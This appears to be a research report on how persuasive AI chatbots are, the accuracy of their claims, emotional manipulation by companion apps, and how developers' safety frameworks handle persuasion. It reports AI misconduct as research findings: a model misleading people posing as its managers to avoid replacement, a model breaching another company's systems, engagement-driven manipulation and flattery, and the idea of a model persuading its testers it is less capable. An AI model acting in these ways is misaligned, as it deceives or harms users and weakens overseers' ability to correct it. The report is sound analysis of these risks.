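All six comparisons favour the newer model, by about 4 points on average, which is moderate evidence that newer models persuade better. Several of the gains are small enough to be due to chance. The comparisons also aren't independent, because an unlucky result for Grok in November would make every rival look improved. On the minimum wage, the gains for Claude and Gemini nearly vanish when agreement is measured on the full five-point scale instead of by counting who ended up on which side.

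The evidence that *general* capability caused the gains is weaker. Chen and colleagues list Grok 4 among the models that brought striking jumps in capability, yet in August it did no better overall than GPT-4.1 and worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash, neither of which is on that list. The newer models also had different post-training, and the two versions of GPT-4o suggest that post-training can matter a great deal. Conversation length changed too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about a fifth more words per conversation than its predecessor, while Grok 4 wrote a tenth fewer in November than in August.

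Changing the prompt affected GPT-5's persuasiveness more than a generation of progress did. GPT-5 moved 20.4% of people when it was simply told to persuade, but only 11.0% with the facts-and-evidence prompt from the *Science* study. The same prompt seemed to help Claude and Grok a little. Using more facts looked like a general rule in 2025, but whether it helps depends on the model.

Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations for the use of ten strategies. Using numbers and naming sources had no clear link with persuasion. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the user ring a state representative, had the strongest link, and GPT-5 made them unusually often under the plain prompt. Persuasion may lead to calls to action rather than the reverse, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who has started to agree. Openly rebutting the user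 was associated with less persuasion, perhaps because chatbots more often rebut users who are still disagreeing.

### Against expert human persuaders

A fairer contest between people and AI would use the same medium for both. Results from such contests were inconclusive until recently, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of any overall difference. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then tested newer models against much better human opponents, with everyone using text chat. Participants didn't learn whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

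The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the top tenth of 1,154 workers in a three-week persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers. Four of the debaters were world champions. They chose the issues, had paid time to prepare, and could win up to £1,000. The AI models still beat the ordinary workers by 8.2 points, the tournament's best by 5.6, the debaters by 4.6 and the canvassers by 5.9.

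The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and look up what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been due to chance, and still lost by 4.1 points.

The AI tied with the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally replied in under a second with nearly 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, its number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely.

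Message length and speed are deployment choices, so a company could remove much of this advantage without changing the model. But an AI that ties with coached champion debaters is still very persuasive. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so we can't tell whether a fast chatbot with short messages, the more realistic product, would lose its advantage.

The AI's speed doesn't explain why a 2026 model would be more persuasive than a 2024 one, since both write far faster than people. One possible explanation is that newer models make more claims, with 37 per conversation compared with 22 in the most persuasive conditions of the *Science* study. But the average effect in the contests with workers and debaters was 13.9 points, lower than the 15.9 reached in those earlier conditions. The issues and control groups differed, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't suggest a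 large increase in persuasive power. Part of the reason may be diminishing returns. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted persuasion to the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 10 to 20 claims would help as much as going from 20 to 40.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the *Science* study, around 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A single conversation may therefore matter little in the long run, but people who use chatbots usually have more than one.

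### More claims, fewer of them true

Chatbots persuade with factual claims, as rational persuasion is supposed to, but the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found this by having a model with web search check 466,769 of the claims, after testing its judgements against those of professional fact-checkers.

The checker rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 78% under most prompts and 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence. This version also made notably more false claims than the less persuasive one from August 2024. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the open-weight models' accuracy by about two points. In the most persuasive conditions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Conversations in those conditions also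 contained four times as many claims, so a typical one would have included six or seven false claims instead of about one.

Making false claims doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one large Llama model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. AISI suggests that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of good ones and starts to use weaker material, which makes it less accurate.

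The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is not inevitable. Training on persuasive conversations made the open-weight models more accurate without making them more persuasive. Among identically trained models, the bigger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. In the later contests, some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. A developer who cared about accuracy might be able to keep most of a model's persuasive power.

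Users are unlikely to enforce accuracy. In the contests, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt lied to. False claims also left people feeling as well informed as true ones did.

Nobody can examine 37 claims in 15 minutes, especially when they arrive 300 words at a time, so it is doubtful how much of the persuasion was rational. The researchers suspected that the AI's pace left people less room to argue back. But opinions that people adopt without much thought usually fade faster, and the AI's effect faded no faster than the human persuaders' effect. People may therefore have thought about the arguments more than the speed suggests.

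### From political opinions to guilt and attachment

The experiments described so far measured opinions on policy, not emotional manipulation. None of the eight prompts in the *Science* study instructed the model to influence the user's feelings. The prompts for storytelling and moral reframing came closest, and both were less persuasive than the prompt for facts.

Some other evidence suggests that models don't persuade mainly through emotion. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which models persuaded people less when prompted to write emotional messages than when prompted to write logical ones. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiment, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief. The Reddit users in Poungpeth and colleagues' audit used emotion and social pressure more than the models did, although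 both gave compliments at about the same rate.

The lesson about facts does not always hold, even within politics, so it does not show that emotional appeals from AI are harmless. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions after talking to a chatbot. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

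That experiment compared eight strategies. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act gained 21.2 points, and starting with small commitments and building to larger ones gained 20.6. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies gained 23.7. Stirring up emotion fell between facts and small commitments. So an emotional strategy that looks weak in studies of opinion was at least as good as facts at getting people to act.

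Across the conditions, success at changing opinions didn't predict success at getting signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that results about attitudes may carry over poorly to behaviour, but the evidence is only suggestive. The correlation in the first experiment was close to zero, but with only 15 conditions the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.5, and the second experiment had only eight conditions. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any correlation hard to find. The chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who disagreed with the petition and produced signatures mostly among people who already supported it, a more informative result because it separates changing a view from getting someone to act on a view they already hold.

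Keeping a lonely person in a conversation is even less like changing their view of housing policy, because there is no proposition to argue for and few facts would help. If larger models persuade better partly because they can supply more claims, as the *Science* study suggests, that advantage would be of little use in making a companion's user feel guilty about leaving. The 1.59 points per tenfold increase might then overstate how emotional influence grows with size, but it might equally understate it if the skill that matters is noticing how a person feels, which these experiments hardly tested.

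The participants also had no prior relationship with the model and expected an argument about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages from friends can be unusually effective, and that their contests did not include persuaders whom the audience already knew and trusted. A companion chatbot is closer to being a persuader of that kind than any model they tested.

The finding on personalisation may be the one that applies least to emotional manipulation. In the *Science* study, personalisation meant giving the model a short profile of the user, with details such as age, party and reasons for an opinion, and it added less than half a point. A good argument about rail fares is much the same for everyone, so a profile adds little. But making someone feel guilty depends on knowing what they might feel guilty about. A companion that has stored the fact that its user is avoiding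 his mother's calls has information that no profile in these experiments contained.

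## The argument that more capable systems change the threat

A chatbot that could identify what its user felt guilty about and exploit it would pose a different kind of risk from an app that sends everyone the same plea. People who hold the capability view expect such systems to arrive, and doubt that good product design will contain them. They think models will keep getting more persuasive, perhaps more so than any human, and that defences suited to today's systems will weaken. They also point out that one company's careful choices don't bind anyone else, and worry that a capable system with aims of its own could manipulate people without being asked to, including the people who oversee it. If they are right, someone needs to track how persuasive models can be, regardless of how current products use that ability.

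### "Mundane and reversible"

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made this case in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its frontier safety framework. He wrote that OpenAI's concerns about persuasion "are mundane and reversible", but he didn't expect the threat to stay that way. He reads the new framework as covering only harms that are instant or beyond remedy, and accepts that a harm people can deal with after it starts may not belong there. But he argues that persuasion might be hard to stop once it had started, because the people affected would have been persuaded not to stop it.

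The old framework's highest level described a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Mowshowitz noted that such a model could presumably also convince people that it was less persuasive than it was, so anyone who tested it by talking to it could be misled.

No experiment described so far comes near that level. In the contests with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's influence on opinions had largely worn off within ten months. The evidence on opinions therefore favours OpenAI.

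Attachment may be harder to reverse. Users were so attached to GPT-4o that their protests brought it back after it was removed, and there is no sign that the model encouraged them to protest.

### Altman's forecast

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in October 2023 that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025), a news summary, says that 2025 proved him right, citing chatbots' constant availability, psychotic states among users and the legal actions that followed. This is poor evidence for the forecast, because a chatbot that agrees with a delusional person at any hour can do terrible harm without being good at changing minds.

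Better evidence now supports about half of what he said. AI now beats champion debaters in text chat, which is superhuman persuasion in a narrow sense. It's less clear that persuasion came first, because Chen and colleagues describe the models of late 2025 as increasingly superhuman in mathematics and coding too.

In the 2025 Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman worried about the whole world talking to one model that keeps learning from those conversations, until "it just subtly convinces you of something" without any intention. The interviewer, Tyler Cowen, replied that he finds people pretty hard to persuade.

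Both explanations could be right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put ChatGPT's audience at 700 million people a week. If ChatGPT changed the minds of 1% of them, all in the same direction, that would be seven million people. The same report lists an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about social media for five minutes with slanted suggestions from an AI. Their beliefs shifted by 13 points, and fewer than 30% noticed the slant. But Altman's worry is as much about reach as about ability, since even a mediocre persuader could influence many people with an audience that large.

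### How much further persuasion can rise

In the contests with workers and debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate score for each of the 318 human persuaders. None exceeded the AI's average of 13.9 points. The highest, from a coached debater, was 9.9.

The AI was also better at persuading people to donate. In one experiment, 18 professional fundraisers competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. Their firm had previously raised more than £800,000 for the charity. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers increased it by 7 pence.

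Participants also rated the AI higher on all seven ways of encouraging a donation that the researchers asked about, including stirring emotion and making people expect to regret refusing. Those ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. A pound is also easy to give away, and about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

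These results don't show that AI is more persuasive than every human. The human persuaders were strangers communicating by text, and within each group they differed very little, with a typical spread of about 0.7 points. Since world champions barely differed from other good debaters, the task may not measure whatever makes some people so persuasive in person.

There may also be a ceiling, and reading speed gives a rough idea of where. Holding the AI to a debater's length and speed, which cut its claims from 37 per conversation to 12, cost it 4.2 points. Suppose that the missing claims explain the loss, and that each further tripling of claims is worth about the same. Then the next 4.2 points would require

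37 × (37 ÷ 12) ≈ 114 claims

At the AI's usual density, that is about 5,900 words, which would take 25 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The actual conversations lasted about 14 minutes, including typing time. A better model might choose better claims, but it can't keep gaining by making more of them.

Attention is another limit. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned how many people would sit through a long, dense political discussion unless a survey paid them to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, and that people outside the laboratory hear competing views and face greater consequences for being wrong. It concludes that the risk could rise sharply or level off.

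These limits apply mainly to political campaigns. Users return to a companion chatbot on their own, so it doesn't have to find an audience every evening, and a plea to stay takes two seconds to read.

### Persuasion without reading minds

A model might also become more persuasive by understanding the person better. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3 already persuades this way. Theory of mind is the ability to understand what people do in terms of what they believe and want. Planning with it means working out what someone believes and wants, then using that to choose what to tell them.

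In one study's game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target lacks some of the facts and at first prefers, say, proposal C, while the persuader wants A. Two particular facts would move the target to A, but a target who learns everything will choose B, so the persuader has to reveal those two facts and withhold others.

In half of the games, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in the other half the persuader had to find out by asking. Each target was either a program that changed its choice only when the facts justified it, a person playing a role with assigned values, or a person acting on their own values. The table shows how often each persuader succeeded.

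| Target | o3, target's mind visible | Humans, target's mind visible | o3, had to ask | Humans, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 65% | 22% | 6% | 29% |
| People with assigned values | 66% | 35% | 51% | 34% |
| People with their own values | 94% | 54% | 43% | 37% |

When o3 had to question the program, it did no better than chance, which the researchers set at 10%. It revealed about twice as many facts as the human persuaders did and asked fewer questions. The same approach worked better against people. With role-playing targets, o3 asked a question in fewer than half of its games on average and still won 51% of them. The researchers suggest that people volunteered what they cared about and tolerated being told so many facts, which would have counted against o3 with the program.

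People in the role-playing games weren't tricked. They almost never chose an option that served their assigned values worse than the one the program would have chosen on the same facts, and in 19% of games they chose a better one.

So o3 can persuade people without working out what they think or want. That counts against the view that current models are expert at reading people, but it also suggests that they could improve. In games where people used their own values, o3's success rate rose from 43% to 94% when it could see what they wanted. These figures come from only 23 and 18 games, though, and the difference is no longer statistically significant if the rules for excluding games are relaxed. The version of o3 tested dates from April 2025, and newer models may plan better.

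### Careful companies bind only themselves

The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because a company's rules don't reach someone who downloads one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity. Neither figure measures persuasion, but if the gap is similar, a developer that holds back a manipulative ability delays its spread by only months.

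A retrained model with 8 billion parameters has already matched a version of GPT-4o at political persuasion. This is a problem for the capability view, because a threshold that applied only to the largest models would not cover that model.

Data may be scarcer than computing power. The small model depended on a reward model trained on tens of thousands of past conversations. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't let researchers share such transcripts with outsiders, partly because, as Hackenburg and colleagues explain, they could be used to train persuasive models. A companion app with millions of users can collect similar data by recording which replies keep people talking or get them to pay.

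Closed models aren't much of an obstacle either, at least for ordinary argument. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, four commercial models argued the assigned political position in every conversation. The experiment didn't test whether they would try to make a lonely person feel guilty, which they might well have refused to do.

Supporters of the deployment view can still reply that a persuasive model on someone's laptop doesn't manipulate anyone until its owner finds people for it to talk to. App stores, messaging services and social networks control much of the access to people, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect them to restrict it further as AI improves. The risk would then also depend on the choices of companies that don't build chatbots.

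### Systems with aims of their own

Evidence that AI can mislead people who rely on it is easy to find. In one experiment listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 108 people spent half an hour on realistic tasks with money at stake and very long documents to work through, and the AI raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. But the report lists this as a measure of capability, and the experiment doesn't show that an AI would mislead people without being asked to.

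Another of the report's examples is closer to what people fear. Researchers told Claude Opus 3 to defend a goal at all costs, then let it find messages suggesting that it was about to be replaced. When people posing as its managers questioned it, the model gave misleading answers. The researchers had not told it to deceive anyone, but they had given it the goal.

AI systems have manipulated people when nobody requested it, as with Williams and colleagues' chatbot and OpenAI's flattering update, but the reward explains the behaviour well enough in both cases. Neither case shows a system manipulating people for a purpose its developers hadn't rewarded, let alone manipulating the developers themselves, and both possibilities remain conjecture.

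Many experts take this conjecture seriously, while others think it implausible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, losing control of a system would require sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity to do so. Early in 2026, it judged that current systems showed early signs of these capabilities, but not at the required level. Deployment is therefore one of the conditions even in the case that seems to best fit the view that risk comes from capabilities.

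People who oversee AI may be no better at sensing false claims than the contest participants were, so judging a model by how honest it sounds may be very unreliable. Checking its work against independent records is much more reliable.

### Memory, voice and agents

Some of today's defences barely work, so more capable systems can hardly weaken them. Telling people that a message came from an AI hasn't made it less persuasive, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people who know a lot about AI are just as easily deceived. New products pose a more basic problem because they can influence someone over months, whereas most tests look at a single message or conversation.

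Memory is the obvious concern. A chatbot that remembers what a user confides already has much of the information that Moore and colleagues had to show o3. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system for persuading the same persona over several years. The system keeps separate records of past conversations, the persona's current trust and receptiveness, which strategies worked, and how the persona negotiates. A salesman can keep similar notes, but not on every customer in the country.

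So far, memory has affected real people less than one might fear. It had little effect in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people repeatedly asked a model for relationship advice. Those whose model used memory or their survey answers clearly noticed that its replies were more personal. Personalisation was linked to differences in how receptive people were to advice and how they shared information about themselves. But many other effects appeared whether or not the model was personalised, which suggests that repeated contact matters more.

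Repetition could matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one conversation shifts an opinion by 13 points and that 40% of the effect survives a month, roughly as in the *Science* study. A single conversation then leaves a shift of about 5 points after a month. If the person has the same conversation every month, the shift eventually reaches about 9 points just before each conversation and 22 just after. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first, which is doubtful, since people may get bored or have little room left to change their opinion. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset from a four-wave study of 770 Italian adults, records persuasion session by session and could help test this assumption.

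Voice might reduce the AI's advantage in factual argument. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, whereas people speak at around 150, and an AI can't usefully talk much faster than its listener can follow. In speech, both sides would make claims at a similar rate, as they did when the AI only tied with the coached debaters. But voice could strengthen appeals to guilt, because a voice can sound hurt. Earlier studies of political messages found only a small benefit from video over text, but they didn't test messages from a companion the listener had talked to every night for a year.

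Personal agents change the threat more than either. In the interview where he worried about subtle influence, Altman also said he hoped for an assistant that connects to all of a person's services and "gets to know you over your life". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents can research people, buy things and deal with third parties, and gives the example of ordering presents for someone they are trying to influence. An agent can also steer people without persuading them of anything, which tests that measure changes of opinion would not detect. For example, an agent that chooses which messages its user sees first could show a friend's invitation too late for the user to accept.

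### What would confirm or refute the argument

| Claim | Standing in December 2026 | Evidence for it would be | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive power will keep rising | True of text so far; a forecast beyond that | Each new generation gains under the same prompt and word limit | Several generations gain nothing while their other abilities improve |
| Careful choices bind only those who make them | Holds now | Apps built on downloaded models manipulate users in ways the large companies have stopped | App stores and platforms keep such apps from finding users |
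| Systems will manipulate people for aims of their own | Conjecture | A model in ordinary use manipulates people towards an end that neither its instructions nor its rewards explain | More capable models repeatedly pass up realistic chances to do so |
| Present defences will weaken | Partly true; mostly a forecast | Influence builds up over months of contact, although each message passes inspection | Influence levels off, or people learn to resist a familiar system |

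The case for tracking capability doesn't require all four claims. If persuasive power might rise, and careful companies can't contain it alone, it makes sense to measure it before it becomes dangerous, which is Mowshowitz's main point. Deciding what to measure is harder, since most existing tests involve political arguments between strangers.

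## What each view asks of companies

A developer that measures how persuasive its model is must also decide what score would stop a release. Supporters of the capability view want developers to decide this before they run the test, because a company that has already paid for a model and announced a date will easily find reasons to accept a high score. The test should also measure the most persuasive output the model can produce, since a refusal to write a guilt trip is little evidence of what a fraudster could get from the same model after retraining it. Because post-training can make a model much more persuasive, developers would have to test again after each major round of post-training and before publishing any weights.

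Supporters of the deployment view would rather change what companies do with their existing models, which doesn't require knowing how persuasive a model could be at its worst. A company could stop rewarding models for thumbs-up ratings and longer conversations, rewrite personas that plead with users, and drop its targets for time spent. It could also keep minors out of romantic role-play and watch for manipulation after release.

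These demands mostly apply to different companies. A small companion app that rents an old, weak model can't set a threshold for it, and the model would probably fall below one anyway. A laboratory with an unreleased model has no product to redesign yet. OpenAI and Google both build leading models and run chatbots with enormous audiences, so they face both sets of demands.

### How OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

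OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came close to what the capability view requires. It made persuasion one of four tracked risks, alongside cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and models acting autonomously. It defined persuasive ability by the kind of human persuasion a model could supply at almost no cost.

| Level | What the model can match or do | What OpenAI could do with it |
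|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Release it |
| Medium | A typical opinion piece, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Release it |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Develop it further, but not release it |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Neither |

OpenAI applied the limits to a model's score with safeguards in place, so it could still release a highly persuasive model if the safeguards worked. It rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion in 2024.

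Today's models would be hard to place on this scale. They beat champion debaters in text chat, which makes them much more persuasive than an ordinary person in conversation. But OpenAI didn't define a "country-wide change agent", and the phrase suggests someone who has a large following and also argues well. If OpenAI had kept the category, its safety staff might now be disagreeing about whether a chatbot that beats debaters is "high", with a release depending on the answer.

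The scale was also a poor fit for emotional manipulation. OpenAI explained its levels in terms of elections, journalism and scams, so an AI companion that kept a lonely user online for another minute would have scored low.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its support for state laws on tracing the origin of AI content.

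This moved OpenAI from the capability view to something close to the deployment view, at least for persuasion. The new measures govern what people may do with its products, and none sets a level of ability at which OpenAI would hold a model back.

### Does persuasion fail OpenAI's criteria?

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists five criteria that a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks it. OpenAI wrote that persuasion doesn't meet them, but didn't say which ones it fails. The last two columns of this table are a judgement based on the evidence so far.

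| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Political persuasion | Emotional manipulation by companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A route from the ability to severe harm | Probably meets it | Uncertain |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Partly meets it | Fails so far |
| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Hard to show | Only if many separate harms count together |
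| Net new | Impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Probably meets it | Partly meets it |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can remedy | Mostly fails | Uncertain |

Political persuasion does worst on the last criterion because the effects of a conversation mostly wear off within months. It doesn't fail completely, though, because temporary opinions can still decide an election.

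OpenAI doesn't say whether small losses spread across many people count as severe harm. If manipulative financial advice cost each of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users $290, the total would be about $200 billion, although nobody would experience it as a disaster. Severity also can't by itself explain why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. The 2023 framework was about catastrophes too, with the same "hundreds of billions of dollars" in its definition, and OpenAI tracked persuasion under it.

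The "net new" criterion is awkward for companions because it makes a manipulative one look less like a risk worth tracking if it needs little capability. Evidence that a fixed sentence can keep people talking supports the deployment view, but it also means that companies could have done much the same in 2021. Only a system that tailors its pleas to each of a million users would clearly be new.

On balance, OpenAI had a reasonable case that persuasion didn't meet its criteria, but a much weaker case for dropping it altogether. Persuasion would have fitted comfortably into the "research categories" that the second version also created for abilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI included nuclear weapons and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) in these categories. For each one, the company commits only to studying the threat, developing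 better tests and publishing summaries where feasible.

### Harmful manipulation returns, without a threshold

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a further document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, intended to show how the company complies with Californian law and the European Union's code of practice. The framework names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and defines it as "the strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples, which don't include companion chatbots, are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

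OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. But the "single incident" condition fits a cyberattack better than it fits unhealthy attachments that form in a million separate conversations.

OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger for each of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, though it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, and it does not currently estimate how likely or severe the harm from manipulation would be, though it does for the other risks. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory because the risk area is so new, which is odd given that it published four levels of persuasion risk in 2023.

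The new framework covers harmful manipulation but sets no test that a model could fail. OpenAI's reason is that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. This is a good argument about influence operations, because a test of one conversation can't reveal that 300 accounts are posting for the same government, while a company that monitors its own service might notice. OpenAI still publishes the results of such investigations, including one in October 2026 on AI-enabled "false front" operations.

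The argument for relying on monitoring is weaker for emotional manipulation, since an affectionate plea looks much like the rest of an affectionate conversation, and the harm may take months to appear. OpenAI also can't monitor people who run the open-weight models it has released. After the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI added a test before launch, which suggests it doesn't consider monitoring enough for every kind of influence.

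### The rewrite announced in August 2026

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI said it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was already rewriting it. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, seemed to be reaching the highest level of danger for cyberattacks. The changes OpenAI outlined concern monitoring, security and keeping models within their instructions, and none of them addresses persuasion.

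OpenAI had apparently not published the rewritten framework by early November. Its *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, still linked to the April 2025 version. The posts it listed on its *Safety* page between October 7 and November 9 include a new Model Spec but no new framework.

The August announcement shows how much a tracked risk can burden a company. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned run of that kind on hold and left many research jobs waiting for better security. It estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI took these steps partly because of the Hugging Face breach and partly because of evidence that Astra might cross a threshold OpenAI had published in advance. Without a similar threshold for persuasion, any pause after a worrying result would be at the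 company's discretion.

How OpenAI's models persuade depends heavily on the company's *Model Spec* (2025), which commits it not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. But stating a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models against their developers' own rules, gave GPT-4.1 an average compliance score of 79%, with lower scores on some important rules, including the one on political manipulation. Newer models may do better.

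In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced its October 2026 revision, which arranges the rules around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the red lines unchanged and the document as a whole similar to the old one. In a passage he quotes that bears directly on emotional manipulation, OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and asks the model to consider how a user might respond with more information or more time to think. A chatbot that followed this advice would let people leave, since few would later be glad that it had kept them talking.

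The same passage includes a warning that the model should not decide privately what someone "really" wants. The two instructions conflict when a user asks the model to play a jealous girlfriend who hates goodbyes. Playing the part may encourage a dependence the user would regret, but refusing treats an adult as incapable of choosing a story. This case would be a useful example to add, since Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases.

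### Google DeepMind's threshold, and two other developers

In the same year that OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own. King describes the threshold as a way to track models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, possibly causing severe harm. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory, and OpenAI uses the same word for its approach, but Google DeepMind has a threshold and a test for it.

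The test builds on nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro by Akbulut and colleagues. Google DeepMind concluded in its November 2025 safety report that the model had not reached the threshold. Beating written information cards by a wide margin, as the model did on finance, is therefore not enough to reach it.

A threshold for persuasion is hard to set because persuasion comes in degrees, and someone has to decide how many extra people must change their minds before the harm is severe. A threshold for biological weapons can refer to a task, such as making a known pathogen, that a model either can or can't help with. Akbulut and colleagues' results also differed so much between subjects and countries that a model might exceed a persuasion threshold for investments in India and fall far below it for politics in Britain.

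The threshold is narrower than its name suggests. It concerns misuse, so it fits a fraudster using a chatbot better than it fits a chatbot that learned guilt trips from its training. King says that Google DeepMind next plans to study audio, video, images and agents, and is working out how to test discussions of deeply held personal beliefs ethically. Some of this work would bring the tests closer to emotional manipulation, but the plans King lists don't include studying relationships with a chatbot that last several months.

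Anthropic has relied more on rules for its model's behaviour. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but set no threshold, saying the ability wasn't yet understood well enough. Its January 2026 constitution for Claude rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses, and says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, not in the way attention-seeking media are. This standard for emotional manipulation is stricter than anything in the frameworks on catastrophic risk. In the *SpecEval* audit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's rules, the best result of any model but still with many failures.

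Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not persuasion. OpenAI says the framework helped inspire its own five criteria. In 2025, Google DeepMind was the only one of these four developers to include persuasion.

### What companies have changed in their products

OpenAI does test for emotional reliance, though outside its framework for severe risks. In October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. The tests measure how a model replies to someone whose attachment to it seems to be displacing other people or obligations. A good reply supports the user's real-world relationships. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment. With 700 million users, that is about a million people.

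In OpenAI's automated test of difficult conversations of this kind, an updated GPT-5 replied as intended 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the version released that August. Most of the improvement came from two months of changes to the same model line, as supporters of the deployment view would predict. But the test scores what the model writes, so it measures propensity and can't show whether attached users became less attached.

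Teenagers have received most of the other safeguards. OpenAI accepted in *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) that companies should build in safeguards by default, and that the responsibility shouldn't fall mainly on parents or young people. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) describes a separate version with stronger protections, features to encourage healthy use and more controls for parents. OpenAI places users in this version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17, or if its software estimates they are under 18.

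Estimating users' ages involves a trade-off between missing minors and misclassifying adults. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 10 million of them under 18, and its software judges 95% of each group correctly. It would miss 500,000 minors and put 4.5 million adults in the teenage version, where they would make up about a third of the users. The company could catch more minors by treating doubtful cases as minors, but this would put even more adults in the teenage version. Some of those adults would complain or leave, so the company has a reason to treat doubtful cases as adults instead.

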